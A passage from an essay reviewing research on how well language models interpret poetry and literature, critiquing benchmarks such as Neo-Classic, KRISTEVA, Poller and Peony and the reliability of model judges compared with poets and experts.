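Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models rely heavily on memorised poems. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They write that the experts' performance is stable across old and new poems, yet they report no expert scores on the old ones. People who love Tang poetry know a lot of it by heart and would probably do worse on unfamiliar poems too. The author task is also harder for the new poems by design, because a model's training data may contain a good deal about a Tang poet but cannot contain anything about a student writing under a pseudonym.

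In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues also told models to give only the answer. When they instead asked for step-by-step analysis and gave a hint about the relevant rule, some of the gaps between old and new poems closed. On parallel couplets, DeepSeek then scored 97% on old poems and 91% on new ones, and Gemini scored 83% and 85%. On tune patterns, Gemini scored 57% and 65%. Most of the scores are based on roughly 100 questions, so differences of less than about 13 points could be chance. But these models seem to rely on memory when they have to answer immediately, and can partly make up for its absence when they can work through the problem first.

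Putting a poem's eight lines in order remained difficult. With detailed guidance on rhyme, tone and structure, Gemini got 36% of the new poems entirely right, GPT-5 Pro 24% and DeepSeek 14%. In one poem, the last two lines mention a flying pigeon and the sending of a letter, which together make up the Chinese idiom for pigeon post. Gemini, GPT-5 Pro and Qwen3-Max treated these lines as one of the parallel couplets that belong in the middle. The lines are connected in meaning, but the models did not account for whether their grammar matched.

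Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may even be better than experts at ordering a poem's ideas once they have the form right. Gemini satisfied the formal rules in 43 of 100 poems and got the order wrong in seven of those. The experts satisfied the rules in 74 and got the order wrong in 26 of those. However, Gemini's 43 poems were probably easier on the whole, so the comparison favours Gemini.

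None of the five tasks requires explaining what a poem means. The missing-word questions come closest, but the correct answer is whichever word the poet used. In one example about waking with a start, "through the years", "several times" and "once again" could all make sense, and the solver needs the tone rules to eliminate two of the four options. Even the experts chose the original word only 65% of the time on the standard version of this task. *Neo-Classic* is good evidence that a poem's fame raises scores on tests of classical poetry, but much weaker evidence of how well models interpret poems that aren't famous.

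### The missing comparison with modern Chinese

No published study seems to have tested the same models on matched passages of classical and modern Chinese, so the size of the performance gap between the two is unknown. *Can Large Language Model Comprehend Ancient Chinese?* (2023) reported that eight models struggled with basic tasks in ancient Chinese despite performing very well in modern languages. Because the tests used different questions, these results cannot show how much of the difference comes from the language.

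Xu and colleagues came closer to comparing classical and modern Chinese by collecting more than 20,000 school exam questions on both. The best model in 2021 got 59% right and human readers 79%, with classical and modern passages combined. Separate scores would still not isolate the effect of language, because the modern passages are more than twice as long on average and their questions focus more on extended metaphors and underlying ideas. Those differences could make the modern passages harder for a model regardless of their language.

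The translation tests already contain the materials for a proper comparison. Researchers could take a little-known classical passage with a reliable modern translation and ask the model the same questions about each version in separate conversations. Since the content is the same, any difference in the scores would come from the wording.

The translations would need care because translators tend to add explanations. The modern version of Wang's couplet states that the wife feels melancholy, so a question about her feelings would be easier to answer from the translation, even for a model that read classical Chinese perfectly. A fair test would need translations that modernise the words and grammar without explaining what the willows mean.

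## Close reading divided into steps in English and German studies

The Persian exam questions tested vocabulary, grammar and meaning separately, but each covered only a few short verses. University teachers divide close reading differently, teaching students to notice something about a passage's wording, connect it with what they know of the period or author, and build an argument from both. Two groups of researchers have tested models on parts of this process, one with passages from university exams and the other with German poems.

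### From student essays to multiple-choice questions

The English department of the University of Texas at Austin teaches close reading in six steps: paraphrase, observe, contextualise, analyse, argue and reflect. Sui and colleagues based their test, *KRISTEVA*, on observing, contextualising and analysing. They collected 49 essays from three exams in an introductory course on classical literature, taken mostly by first-year students. Each essay analysed a short passage from a work the class had studied. They discarded essays graded below 80% and used the revised version when a student had revised an essay for regrading.

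GPT-4o then listed every device the student had mentioned in each essay, with its name, the words quoted, its elements and its purpose. It also listed the background facts the student had brought in and the connections the student had drawn between those facts and the devices. Its instructions let it correct typing errors and shorten long answers, but not add ideas. The researchers put the listed items into templates to make the test's 1,331 questions.

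In the questions about which device or context matters most, and which device goes with a given context, the wrong options were other answers from the same set of questions, so they also came from students. The remaining wrong options came from o1-preview.

The answer key therefore consists of points made by first-year students, as summarised by GPT-4o. The instructor's marking scheme gave credit for each "plausible" claim, which is sensible for beginners, but a plausible claim may not be the best one available. The instructions to GPT-4o include a sample answer in which the purpose of the word choice is "to create an eerie and dark tone that fits throughout the passage", a description that would fit many gloomy passages.

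Two of the three exam texts were English translations, which probably removed most of the difficulty of archaic language. The test is therefore better evidence of how well models interpret figurative language and context than of how well they understand old words.

### A speech from *Medea*

The published example comes from a speech in Euripides' tragedy *Medea*, first performed in 431 BC. Creon, the king of Corinth, has given his daughter in marriage to Medea's husband and now wants to banish Medea because he is afraid of her. She complains that her reputation has harmed her before, assures him that she is incapable of hurting kings, and adds, "In any case, how did you ever hurt me?" The model receives the passage and four questions about that last sentence:

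- Which rhetorical device best describes it?
- What are the specific elements of the device?
- What is its purpose?
- What are its effects on the reader?

Sui and colleagues print these questions without answer options, but their instructions to o1-preview show what the options would be like. When the answer was the name of a device, o1-preview had to add three other devices that "might also appear" in the same words. If the student had answered "rhetorical question", the four options might be rhetorical question, irony, hyperbole and personification. Rhetorical question is right because Medea does not expect Creon to answer. Irony is also right, since Creon has hurt her badly and will be dead by the end of the play, but a model that chose it would lose the mark.

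The question about purpose has the same problem. Medea's sentence calms Creon and alarms an audience that knows what she is capable of. A good critic would mention both effects, but the answer key contains whichever one the student happened to write down.

Six of the 11 kinds of question concern stylistic features like this one, and three concern context, meaning the historical, cultural, literary or biographical background. For Medea's speech, the relevant context might be the weak position of a foreign woman in a Greek city, which a model would have to recall because these lines do not mention it. The last two combine features with context. A model might have to choose the device that this background best helps to explain and then describe the connection, for example that a foreigner without a protector has good reason to flatter a king.

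### Easy and hard steps

Sui and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and many smaller open models. They also had three PhD students answer a sample of the questions. For each task, the table gives the best model score, the students' weighted average and the best student score.

| Task | Questions | Best model | Average PhD student | Best PhD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a device | 209 | 49.3% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
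| Locating a device | 144 | 98.6% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Identifying its elements | 209 | 83.3% | 67.3% | 91.7% |
| Explaining its purpose | 166 | 67.5% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Choosing the most significant device | 53 | 62.3% | 28.8% | 75.0% |
| Explaining that device's effect | 160 | 75.6% | 58.5% | 71.4% |
| Choosing a relevant context | 139 | 67.6% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| Choosing the most significant context | 42 | 35.7% | 25.1% | 66.7% |
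| Explaining that context's significance | 76 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Matching a device to a context | 66 | 47.0% | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| Explaining how the two are connected | 67 | 91.0% | 78.2% | 100% |

The models scored from 49.7% for OLMoE-1B-7B to 69.7% for Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, or from 32% to 59% after correction for guessing. Sui and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 benefited from training on data resembling textbooks, but its lead over Qwen2.5-32B was only 16 questions out of 1,331, which is too small to need explaining. They also describe Gemma-2-27B as an exception to the general rule that larger models do better. Its printed overall score is 63.6%, but its scores on the 11 tasks give an overall score of 66.2%, which is higher than that of either smaller Gemma model, so the exception probably results from a misprint.

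Locating a device was too easy to distinguish good models from bad ones, since even Gemma-2-2B, the smallest, got 93.8% of these questions right. But no model reached 50% when it had to name the device in a given phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar trouble naming devices in Persian verse, so models may well be weak on the terminology. In this test, though, a model could also lose marks for naming a device that really was there.

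In the two tasks that combine features with context, the best model scored 91% when explaining a connection but only 47% when matching a device to a context, even though matching sounds easier. The wrong options probably account for much of the difference. In the explaining task, the model is given the correct pair and picks the best of four explanations, three of which o1-preview wrote to be less convincing. In the matching task, the options are devices that students found in the passage, and more than one may suit the context.

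Sui and colleagues acknowledge that wrong options written by a language model may make the test easier for language models. They could check this by giving models the options without the passage, since any model that still chose correctly would be relying on how the options were worded. o1-preview, which wrote most of the wrong options, had no obvious advantage, as its overall score of 66.8% was slightly below GPT-4o's 67.5%.

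Reasoning before answering made little difference either. Sui and colleagues report that models that reason first, such as o1-preview, did best on three of the tasks that require several steps. But on two of those tasks o1-preview only tied for first place with models that answered directly, and on the third, matching, it beat GPT-4o by two questions.

The least convincing tasks involve choosing the most significant device or context. The PhD students averaged 28.8% and 25.1% on these, no better than random guessing, and two of the three got every question about the most significant device wrong. The "correct" device seems to be whichever one a student discussed at greater length, and other readers could reasonably have chosen another.

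### The comparison with experienced readers

Sui and colleagues' conclusion that models trail experienced human readers on 10 of the 11 tasks holds only for the highest-scoring PhD student on each task, who is not always the same person. The average PhD student beat the best model on three tasks (naming a device, choosing a relevant context, and matching the two), tied with it on one, and scored lower on the other seven. Overall, the PhD students averaged 65.6%, below Phi-4 and at least six other models.

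Comparing the average person with the best of 19 models on each task is also unfair, this time to the people. Compared with Phi-4 alone, the average PhD student did better on four tasks and worse on seven. The strongest of the three students, who studied Classics, scored 74.7% overall and beat Phi-4 on eight tasks.

These comparisons depend on how many questions each person answered, but the sentence that should give the sample size is missing its number. The other figures allow an estimate. The PhD students each took one or two short tests, with three essays per test. An essay produced about 27 questions on average, so a test probably had around 80. The weighted averages imply that the strongest student gave about 20% of the answers and the other two gave about 38% and 42%, which fits one test for the strongest student and two for each of the others.

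With about 80 questions, a score of 74.7% has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the strongest student's five-point lead over Phi-4 could be chance. Scores on single tasks are much less certain, since that student's 40% on matching and 60% on explaining connections probably mean two and three right out of five. Taking the best of several such scores also makes people look better than they are. If three people each guessed the answers to five four-option questions, there would be a 28% chance that at least one of them scored 60% or more. No model scored that high on matching.

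The PhD students may also have scored below their ability. Two of them found the multiple-choice format hard to get used to, and the third felt short of time. They had the class materials but not enough time to read them all. People would probably do better answering in their own words, as Sui and colleagues expect, but models might too.

The bigger problem is that the PhD students often disagreed with one another. When two of them answered the same test, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.52 in one case and 0.64 in the other. If a PhD student disagrees with both a colleague and a first-year's essay, it is far from clear that the PhD student is wrong. The scores do show that these models were about as good as PhD students at picking out the answer a competent first-year had given.

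Nobody seems to have published *KRISTEVA* scores for newer models. The nearest substitute is Thai and Iyyer's test, where the task is to find a critic's missing quotation in a novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.5% right, human experts 50%, and the best open model 29.1%. On *KRISTEVA*, an open model came first and GPT-4o was only a few points ahead of much smaller models. Finding a quotation in a novel is a different skill from analysing a short passage, but the contrast suggests that multiple-choice questions can hide large differences between models.

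### German poems examined layer by layer

Poems can also be divided by layer, from sound to meaning. For *Do Large Language Models understand literature?*, Jannidis, Kleymann and colleagues (2025) questioned models about two German poems, one very well known and one unknown. They covered nine aspects: metre, rhyme, assonance (the repetition of vowel sounds), vocabulary, phrases, syntax, figurative language, titles and meaning. They tested these at three levels, which they call general knowledge, expert knowledge, and abstraction and transfer.

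The models were very good at meaning and figurative language but struggled with rhythm and sound. Their performance depended more on the aspect of the poem than on the level of the question. The study was qualitative and covered only two poems, so it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes. But it suggests that metaphor is one of the easier parts of a poem for them, contrary to what many people would expect.

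The weakness with sound is probably due to how models take in text. The basic pattern of Shakespeare's Sonnet 73 alternates unstressed and stressed syllables, but in the line "Bare ruin'd choirs, where late the sweet birds sang", many readers would stress "Bare" and slow down over "sweet birds sang". The spelling does not mark those stresses. A language model also divides text into words and fragments of words, and the fragments often do not match syllables. Unlike a child, who can hear stress, a model has to learn about it indirectly from dictionaries, rhymes and written discussions of verse.

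Translation provides further evidence that form is difficult for models. Klumpp's *Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry* measured how well models preserved metre and rhyme when translating Shakespeare's 154 sonnets into German. The models did worse than professional translators, especially at reproducing the rhyme scheme, although the prompt made a significant difference. The task tests writing rather than analysis, so a model might correctly describe the rhyme scheme of Sonnet 73 and still fail to find German rhymes that keep the sense.

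Jannidis and colleagues define "understanding" in terms of specific tasks, so that they can assess what models do without treating them as people. By this definition, a model can understand a poem's metaphors without understanding its metre, and the question in their title has no single answer. Sui and colleagues try to avoid saying that models understand anything, and when they do say it, they mean it in the way that people attribute human qualities to a book.

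A task-based definition is practical, but a model can complete a task by recalling the standard account of a famous poem. Including an unknown poem helps with this problem. Jannidis and colleagues also found that models preferred established interpretations to original ones and seldom changed cultural perspective unless explicitly prompted. The models were therefore at least partly able to change perspective, and their later training may be why they seldom did so unprompted.

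### Whether the parts add up to close reading

Dividing close reading into steps helps beginners and makes a model's mistakes easier to trace. But a close reading has to argue for something. The course exams left out the "argue" step for lack of time, so the questions derived from them omit it too.

The questions also supply much of what a reader would have to work out. A question about a device's purpose already names the device, quotes the words and describes its elements, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. Phi-4 scored 49.3% on naming devices, 67.5% on explaining their purpose and 37.9% on matching them to contexts. If these results were independent and the model had to get all three steps right, it would succeed about one time in eight. That estimate is too low, because a good essay doesn't have to discuss the same device as the student did. But it shows that a model can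 score respectably on separate steps and still have a poor chance of completing the whole sequence.

The answers also don't have to agree with each other. A model could get one mark for answering that Medea's question is a calculated attempt to calm Creon and another for answering that it expresses her sincere goodwill, as long as each answer matched what some student had written. An essay that included both readings without explaining the contradiction would be bad.

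Some of the steps may not be necessary. The English PhD student named only 43.5% of the devices correctly but correctly answered every question about how devices and contexts are connected, although there were probably only about seven of these. A reader can understand the effect of Medea's question without knowing the name of the device. A weakness in metre is more serious, because if a model misplaces the stresses, anything it says about how the rhythm supports the meaning will be unfounded.

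Research in schools gives another reason not to rely on a total score. *Reliability of AI in the domain of literary literacy* (Frederking, 2025) describes a German test that divides literary ability into five skills: understanding a text's content and its scope for interpretation, explaining what its form contributes, applying background knowledge, noticing features of style, and recognising the emotions a text is meant to produce. Earlier studies found that the five skills were clearly distinct statistically, and that literary ability as a whole was distinct from ordinary reading ability. A student who is good at one skill may therefore be weak at another. Models' abilities may not divide in the same way, but results on the German poems suggest that they are uneven too.

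*From annotation to reasoning* (2026) argues that each task gives evidence about only one aspect of interpretation, and proposes open-ended assignments in which a model must give reasons for its answer. Markers would see several human responses, to show them that a question can have more than one good answer, and would have to judge an unexpected interpretation against the text. That would deal with the problem of irony in Medea's question.

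Sui and colleagues also plan to test free responses, and they already have most of what they need. They could give models the original exam and ask the instructor to grade the results, mixed with students' essays and without knowing who wrote which. The models would then have to choose which details to discuss. But the marking scheme awards most of its 25 marks for separate features, contexts and claims, so an essay of good but unconnected points could still get a high grade. The instructor would need to add marks for the argument, and could check whether it fits the rest of the play. For example, a writer who took Medea's reassurances to Creon at face value would have to explain why she later kills his daughter with poison that also kills him.

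## Living poets mark a model's readings of their own poems

Living poets can judge whether a model has understood what they meant. *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?* reports a test in which six Chinese poets each supplied eight recent poems, GPT-4 interpreted all 48, and each poet marked the interpretations of their own work. The marks averaged about 79 out of 100. Language models gave the same interpretations much higher marks, so tests of literary interpretation that rely on a model judge may overstate how well models perform.

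### Nine marks for each poem

The researchers gave a January 2024 version of GPT-4 each poem in Chinese, with its title and a list of qualities to discuss. In early trials, its responses described 18 of the 48 poems as incomplete, so the researchers added a sentence to the prompt stating that each poem was complete. Modern Chinese poems have no fixed length or rhyme scheme to show where they end, which may explain the mistake.

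The poets gave each interpretation eight marks from 0 to 100. A mark of 0 meant that GPT-4's account of a quality was completely inconsistent with what the poet intended, and 100 meant that it matched completely. Five of the poets had written ordinary modern poems, and the sixth had written eight allusive ones, which are modern in form and outlook but use images and historical figures from ancient Chinese literature.

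| Quality | What GPT-4 had to explain | 40 ordinary poems | 8 allusive poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | What the poem is about | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Language | The character of its wording | 79.1 | 73.8 |
| Imagery | Its images and what they do | 81.2 | 81.3 |
| Rhetorical techniques | Figures such as metaphor and simile | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Rhythm | Pauses, line breaks and stanzas | 76.2 | 82.5 |
| Defamiliarisation | Ways it makes familiar things strange | 79.4 | 77.5 |
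| Thought and emotion | The ideas and feelings it expresses | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Modernity | Whether its outlook is modern | 79.9 | 82.5 |

Some of these marks were easier to earn than others. All 48 poems are modern, so GPT-4 could answer "yes" every time it was asked whether a poem was modern. It also described the language of many poems in the same general terms, for example as succinct and direct. The researchers complain that such remarks miss what is distinctive about each poem, yet the poets still gave 79 for language on the ordinary poems. A vague remark seldom contradicts what a poet intended, so it loses few marks on a scale based on agreement with the poet.

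The ninth mark was for choosing the poem's most poetic sentence. GPT-4 scored 100 if the poet agreed with its choice, 50 if the sentence was poetic but not the best, and 0 if it was not poetic. It scored 100 on 20 of the 48 poems (42%), 50 on 25 and 0 on three. The researchers call this unsatisfactory, though random choices would have matched the poets' far less often, since the poems average about 16 lines. Nobody asked the poets to pick the best sentence in one another's poems, and they might not have done any better.

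One of GPT-4's choices was a phrase about grinding an iron rod into a needle, a stock Chinese proverb about perseverance. GPT-4 explained the proverb correctly but did not consider its role in the poem. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 tends to judge sentences in isolation.

The one poem printed in full, "The Matter of Being Drunk", suggests the same thing. A drunk man drains the world's troubles from his cup in one gulp and lies down at the side of the road. He is a rock on the road, then a fish stranded on the rock, then a bone inside the fish, and finally a fishbone stuck in the road's throat. GPT-4's reading mentions the rock, the fish and the bone, and interprets the poem as being about isolation and escape, which is reasonable. But it doesn't mention that each image is placed on or inside the one before, or that the man who swallowed the world's troubles ends up stuck in a throat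 himself. GPT-4 chose an earlier simile as the most poetic sentence, in which drink surges in the stomach like waves against an embankment.

### Comparisons with and without "like"

The researchers found that GPT-4 reliably recognised comparisons marked by a word such as "like", "as" or "is". It was much weaker at recognising comparisons without such a word, and sometimes failed completely. It correctly explained a line in which mountain ranges resemble a giant hurrying on his way. But it mistook the line "When your message arrives on my phone, I hear your voice" for personification, although the line gives no human quality to the phone or the message and only describes one thing following from another.

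A word like "resemble" signals a comparison and usually shows which two things are being compared. Without such a word, a reader first has to decide whether the sentence is figurative, and GPT-4 got that wrong with the phone message. The researchers give examples of this difference but no counts, so its size is unknown. It still affects how to interpret the Serbian experiment, in which Ichien and colleagues rewrote every metaphor in the form "X is Y". This gave GPT-4 the kind of cue it seems to depend on and removed the need to find the metaphor.

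Marked comparisons may also explain the highest score in the table, 88.8 for rhetorical techniques in the eight allusive poems. The lowest score, 73.8 for language, comes from the same poems. One of them is about Qu Yuan, a poet of the fourth and third centuries BC, and describes him "carrying wrinkles and late spring". GPT-4 noticed an obviously ancient phrase elsewhere in the poem but classed "wrinkles" and "late spring" as modern language. Both are common images in classical poetry, but they don't look old because the words are still in ordinary use. Crystal describes the same difficulty with Shakespeare's vocabulary.

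This is limited evidence that old language causes trouble even in a new poem. Over the eight poems, the marks for language totalled 30 fewer than those for content, a difference that could come from three poems marked 70 instead of 80. The allusive poems also averaged 80.3 over all eight qualities, slightly more than the 79.1 for the ordinary ones. The poet who wrote them may have marked more generously than the other five.

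### What the poets' marks can and can't settle

The researchers conclude that GPT-4's interpretations align with the poets' intentions in over 73% of cases, but the results contain no such count. The figure seems to be the lowest average in the table, 73.75 for language, with a percentage sign added. That average could mean that all eight interpretations were about three-quarters right, or that six were nearly perfect and two were useless. It doesn't show that GPT-4 understood 73% of the poems, or how many readers would accept its interpretations.

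Only one poet marked each interpretation, so the marks don't separate the poet's generosity from the quality of GPT-4's answer. Having a second poet mark the same answers would have helped. Mixing in some interpretations written by people would also have helped, because without them there is no way to tell whether 79 is a poor mark or about what a good critic would get.

Results can depend heavily on who does the marking. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a model judge's marks for 1,600 news summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five online workers. The workers agreed well with one another, so they were not marking at random. News summaries are much simpler than poems, and the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's marks. Still,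 a model's measured agreement with one poet may not hold for other poets, let alone critics.

The researchers call the poet's intention a "definitive" benchmark. Critics dispute whether intention fixes what a poem means, but it is useful as a practical answer key. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarize 25 unpublished stories by nine writers. The writers then marked the summaries of their own stories. One summary stated that a narrator had decided to stay on a mountain's summit, when the writer had meant that the narrator died there. Another reader might have missed the mistake.

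The same study shows how authors can be too lenient. The writers marked each summary from 1 to 4 for its analysis of the story's themes, and most of them later highlighted individual errors. Summaries with full marks for analysis still contained an average of 1.22 unsupported interpretations. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the writers may have been impressed to find any analysis at all. One writer praised a summary for "analysis that even I—the writer—hadn't done". That is a sensible response, but it means the mark no longer measures how well the summary matches what the author intended.

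GPT-4 is also an old model. The poets' marks show that a model from early 2024 could usually give a fair account of a new poem by a living poet, but they are poor evidence about models from late 2026, which may well notice details that GPT-4 missed, such as what happens in the road's throat.

### Models mark the same interpretations

The researchers next asked four models, o1-preview, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Plus and Qwen2.5-Max, to mark GPT-4's interpretations by the same rules. The models' averages ranged from about 82 to 97 across the eight qualities and both groups of poems. GPT-4o came closest to the poets on the ordinary poems, but its overall average of 90.6 was still 11.5 points higher than theirs.

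For the allusive poems, the model judges scored GPT-4's explanations of rhetorical techniques between 87.5 and 90, almost exactly the poet's score. They scored its explanations of language between 90 and 92.5, at least 16 points above the poet's score. A benchmark that used these judges would have reported that GPT-4 explained the poems' language about as well as their metaphors, and would have missed its trouble with classical images.

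Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness when models marked 150 new poems in the Tang style. The model judges did not penalise serious faults of metre and tone that two scholars of classical poetry identified in some of the poems. On poems written by the model Gemma, the judges' marks for theme agreed fairly well with the scholars' (a correlation of 0.62), but their marks for following the rules of verse did not (−0.18).

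### Asking the judge to be the poet

In *Poller*, the same team (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tried to make model judges mark more like poets. They reused the 40 ordinary poems and the five poets' marks, with four judges: GPT-4-Turbo, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Turbo. They collected 37 articles about the poets, 13 giving the poets' own views on poetry and 24 by critics discussing their other poems. They condensed these into a profile of each poet and told the judge to play that poet. In the most successful version, the judge also had to state its role before marking.

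The poets' average was 79.08. These are the judges' averages:

| Judge | Without a profile | With the poet's profile | With the profile and a stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.46 | 89.60 | 84.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.69 | 88.60 | 85.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.09 | 90.96 | 85.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 87.66 | 92.66 | 85.68 |

Qwen2.5-Turbo came closest to the poets' marks without a profile, DeepSeek-R1 with one, and GPT-4-Turbo once the judges had to state their role, although by then all four were within a point of each other. GPT-4-Turbo had given the highest marks at first, perhaps because it was marking its own work. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other three judges' marks were also too high.

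The profile alone helped two judges and made the other two more generous. Adding the stated role lowered all four judges' scores to about six or seven points above the poets'. Wang and colleagues conclude that stating the role strengthens the model's identity as the poet. But they never tested a stated role without a profile, so it is unclear how much the information about the poets contributed. As printed, the instructions also differ in that the most successful version does not mention the most poetic sentence, while the other versions with a profile ask the judge to mark it too.

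GPT-4-Turbo's marks for the poem about the drunk man show the change. Without a profile, it gave 100 for six qualities, including imagery, and 90 for the other two, although the comment on imagery grouped the poem's traffic with animals and natural disasters. When playing the poet, it gave 80 for imagery and 75 for rhythm, and wrote that the reader had not explored how the images worked. This criticism is fair, but it applies to nearly any short commentary, and GPT-4-Turbo did not point out anything in the poem that the reader had missed. The poet's own marks for this interpretation are not published, so we can't tell whether the lower marks were closer to them.

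A more serious problem is that *Poller* measures error by comparing the judge's average over 40 poems with the poets' average, and does not report whether the judge gave higher marks to the interpretations that the poets preferred. A judge that gave 79 for everything would have an average error of 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 for the best judge in the study. Qwen2.5-Turbo may have done something similar. Without a profile, it averaged exactly 90.00 for five of the eight qualities and exactly 80.00 for rhythm, which suggests that it gave each of these the same mark nearly every time.

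Wang and colleagues also used the improved judges to score GPT-4 when it discussed only one quality of a poem at a time. The average score rose from 78.45 to 79.00 for rhetorical techniques and from 78.25 to 86.50 for defamiliarisation. The researchers conclude that a narrower question improves a model's understanding of poetry. But the new averages cover 20 poems, compared with 40 for the old ones, and no poet marked the new answers. The larger increase might be real, but it might also come from a judge that gives higher scores to longer discussions of a single point.

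### What generous marking does to a benchmark

If a judge added 14 points to every answer, the ranking of the models would not change, and researchers could measure the excess on a sample and subtract it. Uneven generosity is harder to correct because it can hide a particular weakness, as it did with the language of the allusive poems. High marks also make it harder to distinguish a good interpretation from an excellent one.

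The models used as judges in *Reading Subtext* marked the summaries more generously than the writers did, and their marks did not closely match the writers'. Claude 2.1 gave an average of 3.67 out of 4, while the writers gave 3.01. It gave 85% of the summaries full marks for analysis, while the writers gave full marks to 39%. Its marks had no significant correlation with theirs. GPT-4's correlation with the writers was 0.46 for coverage of the important events but only 0.21 for analysis, the quality closest to literary interpretation.

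Model judges seem more reliable for comparing systems than for marking single pieces of work. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on stories, reports that these judges rank story-writing systems much as people do, but agree only moderately to weakly with people on individual stories. A judge can therefore rank models correctly on a benchmark and still be no use to a student who wants to know whether one interpretation is sound.

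Lenient grading is most harmful when a test is meant to find mistakes. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five model judges were more lenient than human experts, so they underestimated how often the tested models were wrong. The fifth, GPT-5.4, gave an average mark about one percentage point below the experts', but its marks still differed from theirs by about ten points on average, some higher and some lower.

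### Newer judges and better answer keys

Newer models do not always mark generously. The most relevant test is *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), which uses questions on language and literature with ideal answers written by experts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, gave an average mark of 33.4%, while human experts gave 39.7%. On the literary analysis questions, the averages were 26.0% from Sol and 35.1% from the experts. Sol marked answers to reworded versions of the questions, so some of the gap may come from differences in the answers, but Sol and the experts ranked the tested models almost identically.

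Sol is a much stronger model than the judges in *Poller*, and its task was easier. The *Poller* judges received the poem and GPT-4's interpretation and had to work out the poem's meaning themselves, while Sol could check each answer against what an expert had written. Other results suggest that having a reference answer matters. GPT-4o scored the Chinese interpretations generously, but it scored Llama 3.3's interpretations of Arabic poems harshly when Alghallabi and colleagues gave it reference explanations, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) also describes an earlier test on literary questions in which even small judges, given a reference answer, ranked answers much as people did.

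A reference answer helps only if the judge can apply it. Foster and colleagues also used a smaller judge, Qwen3 14B, which gave more credit than Sol to 24.7% of the same answers and less to 8.8%. One question concerns a man in a bright shirt who gives a friend a gardener's phone number. She asks where he got "this number", and he replies that he found it in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean a piece of clothing. One model explained that he had bought a record and given her the track number of a song about a gardener. Sol gave this explanation no marks, but Qwen3 14B gave it full marks because it involved a double meaning, even though Qwen3 14B had been given the expert's answer.

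Research on student essays shows how much LLM judges can vary in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. Eleven marked more harshly than the human markers, by up to 189 points, and one was 30 points more generous. The models' correlations with the human marks did not reflect these differences, since all 12 fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points. If a benchmark changed its judge in this way, its scores could fall steeply even though the models being tested had not changed.

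Using several models as judges does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low, so averaging their marks did not correct the error. If models judging literary interpretations behave the same way, they will undervalue the unusual readings that a good critic would most want to reward.

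Researchers can use a sample of human marks to correct a judge's average, but not its disagreements with people about individual answers. Sunkavalli found that adjusting each judge with 100 essays marked by people reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays.

The Chinese poets could help test whether a current model judges poetry any better. *Poller* gave its judges the poets' general views and critics' comments on their other poems, but no explanation of the poems being marked. Each poet could write a paragraph on what they meant in each poem, and a current model could mark GPT-4's interpretations with and without it. The researchers already have the poets' marks for all 48 poems, so they could compare the model's marks with them poem by poem. A second poet should mark the same interpretations, because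 a model that disagrees with the author no more than another poet does is probably as good a judge as this kind of marking allows.

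## Restoring the order and missing lines of modern Chinese poems

When poets mark explanations of their own work, the scores depend on how generous each poet is. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling a poem or removing part of it, then asking a model to restore the original. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 800 contemporary Chinese poems in *Do Large Language Models Perform Well on Comprehending Poetic Logic*. Their test, Peony, has 4,355 four-option questions.

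Of the six models tested, Gemini 3 Pro did best, averaging 74.01%, and GPT-5.1 did worst, averaging 46.98%. Random guessing would earn about 25%. Lan and colleagues conclude that all six models have substantial limitations. But five professional poets who answered a sample of the questions averaged only 51.44%, so the models' wrong answers probably don't all come from misreading.

### Four kinds of question

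Modern Chinese poems often leave out the words that connect one statement to the next. Lan and colleagues use the term "poetic logic" for the links of imagery, feeling and theme that hold such poems together. They test it with four tasks.

In the 436 stanza-ordering questions, a model must restore the original order of a poem's shuffled stanzas. One question uses "Zhuangzi and Reflection", about the ancient philosopher who dreamed he was a butterfly. The poem opens with his dream, turns to a speaker who has been reading, and ends with an address to Zhuangzi, in which today's restless people are all reflections in his "autumn water". That phrase comes from a chapter, available online as Chinese Text Project's *The Floods of Autumn*, in which a proud river god reaches the sea and discovers how small he is. The poem also calls Zhuangzi "lacquer-garden clerk", after a post he once held. 汪 (2025),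 in *以“木”解《庄》*, connects that post with Zhuangzi's many thoughts about trees.

A solver can rule out two of the four options without knowing any of this, because one sentence runs from the end of the second stanza ("and I, at last, through reading") into the start of the third ("caught up with my own former self"), and those options separate the two stanzas. The other two options differ in whether the poem begins or ends with the dream. It begins with the dream, but a poem that returned to it at the end would also make sense.

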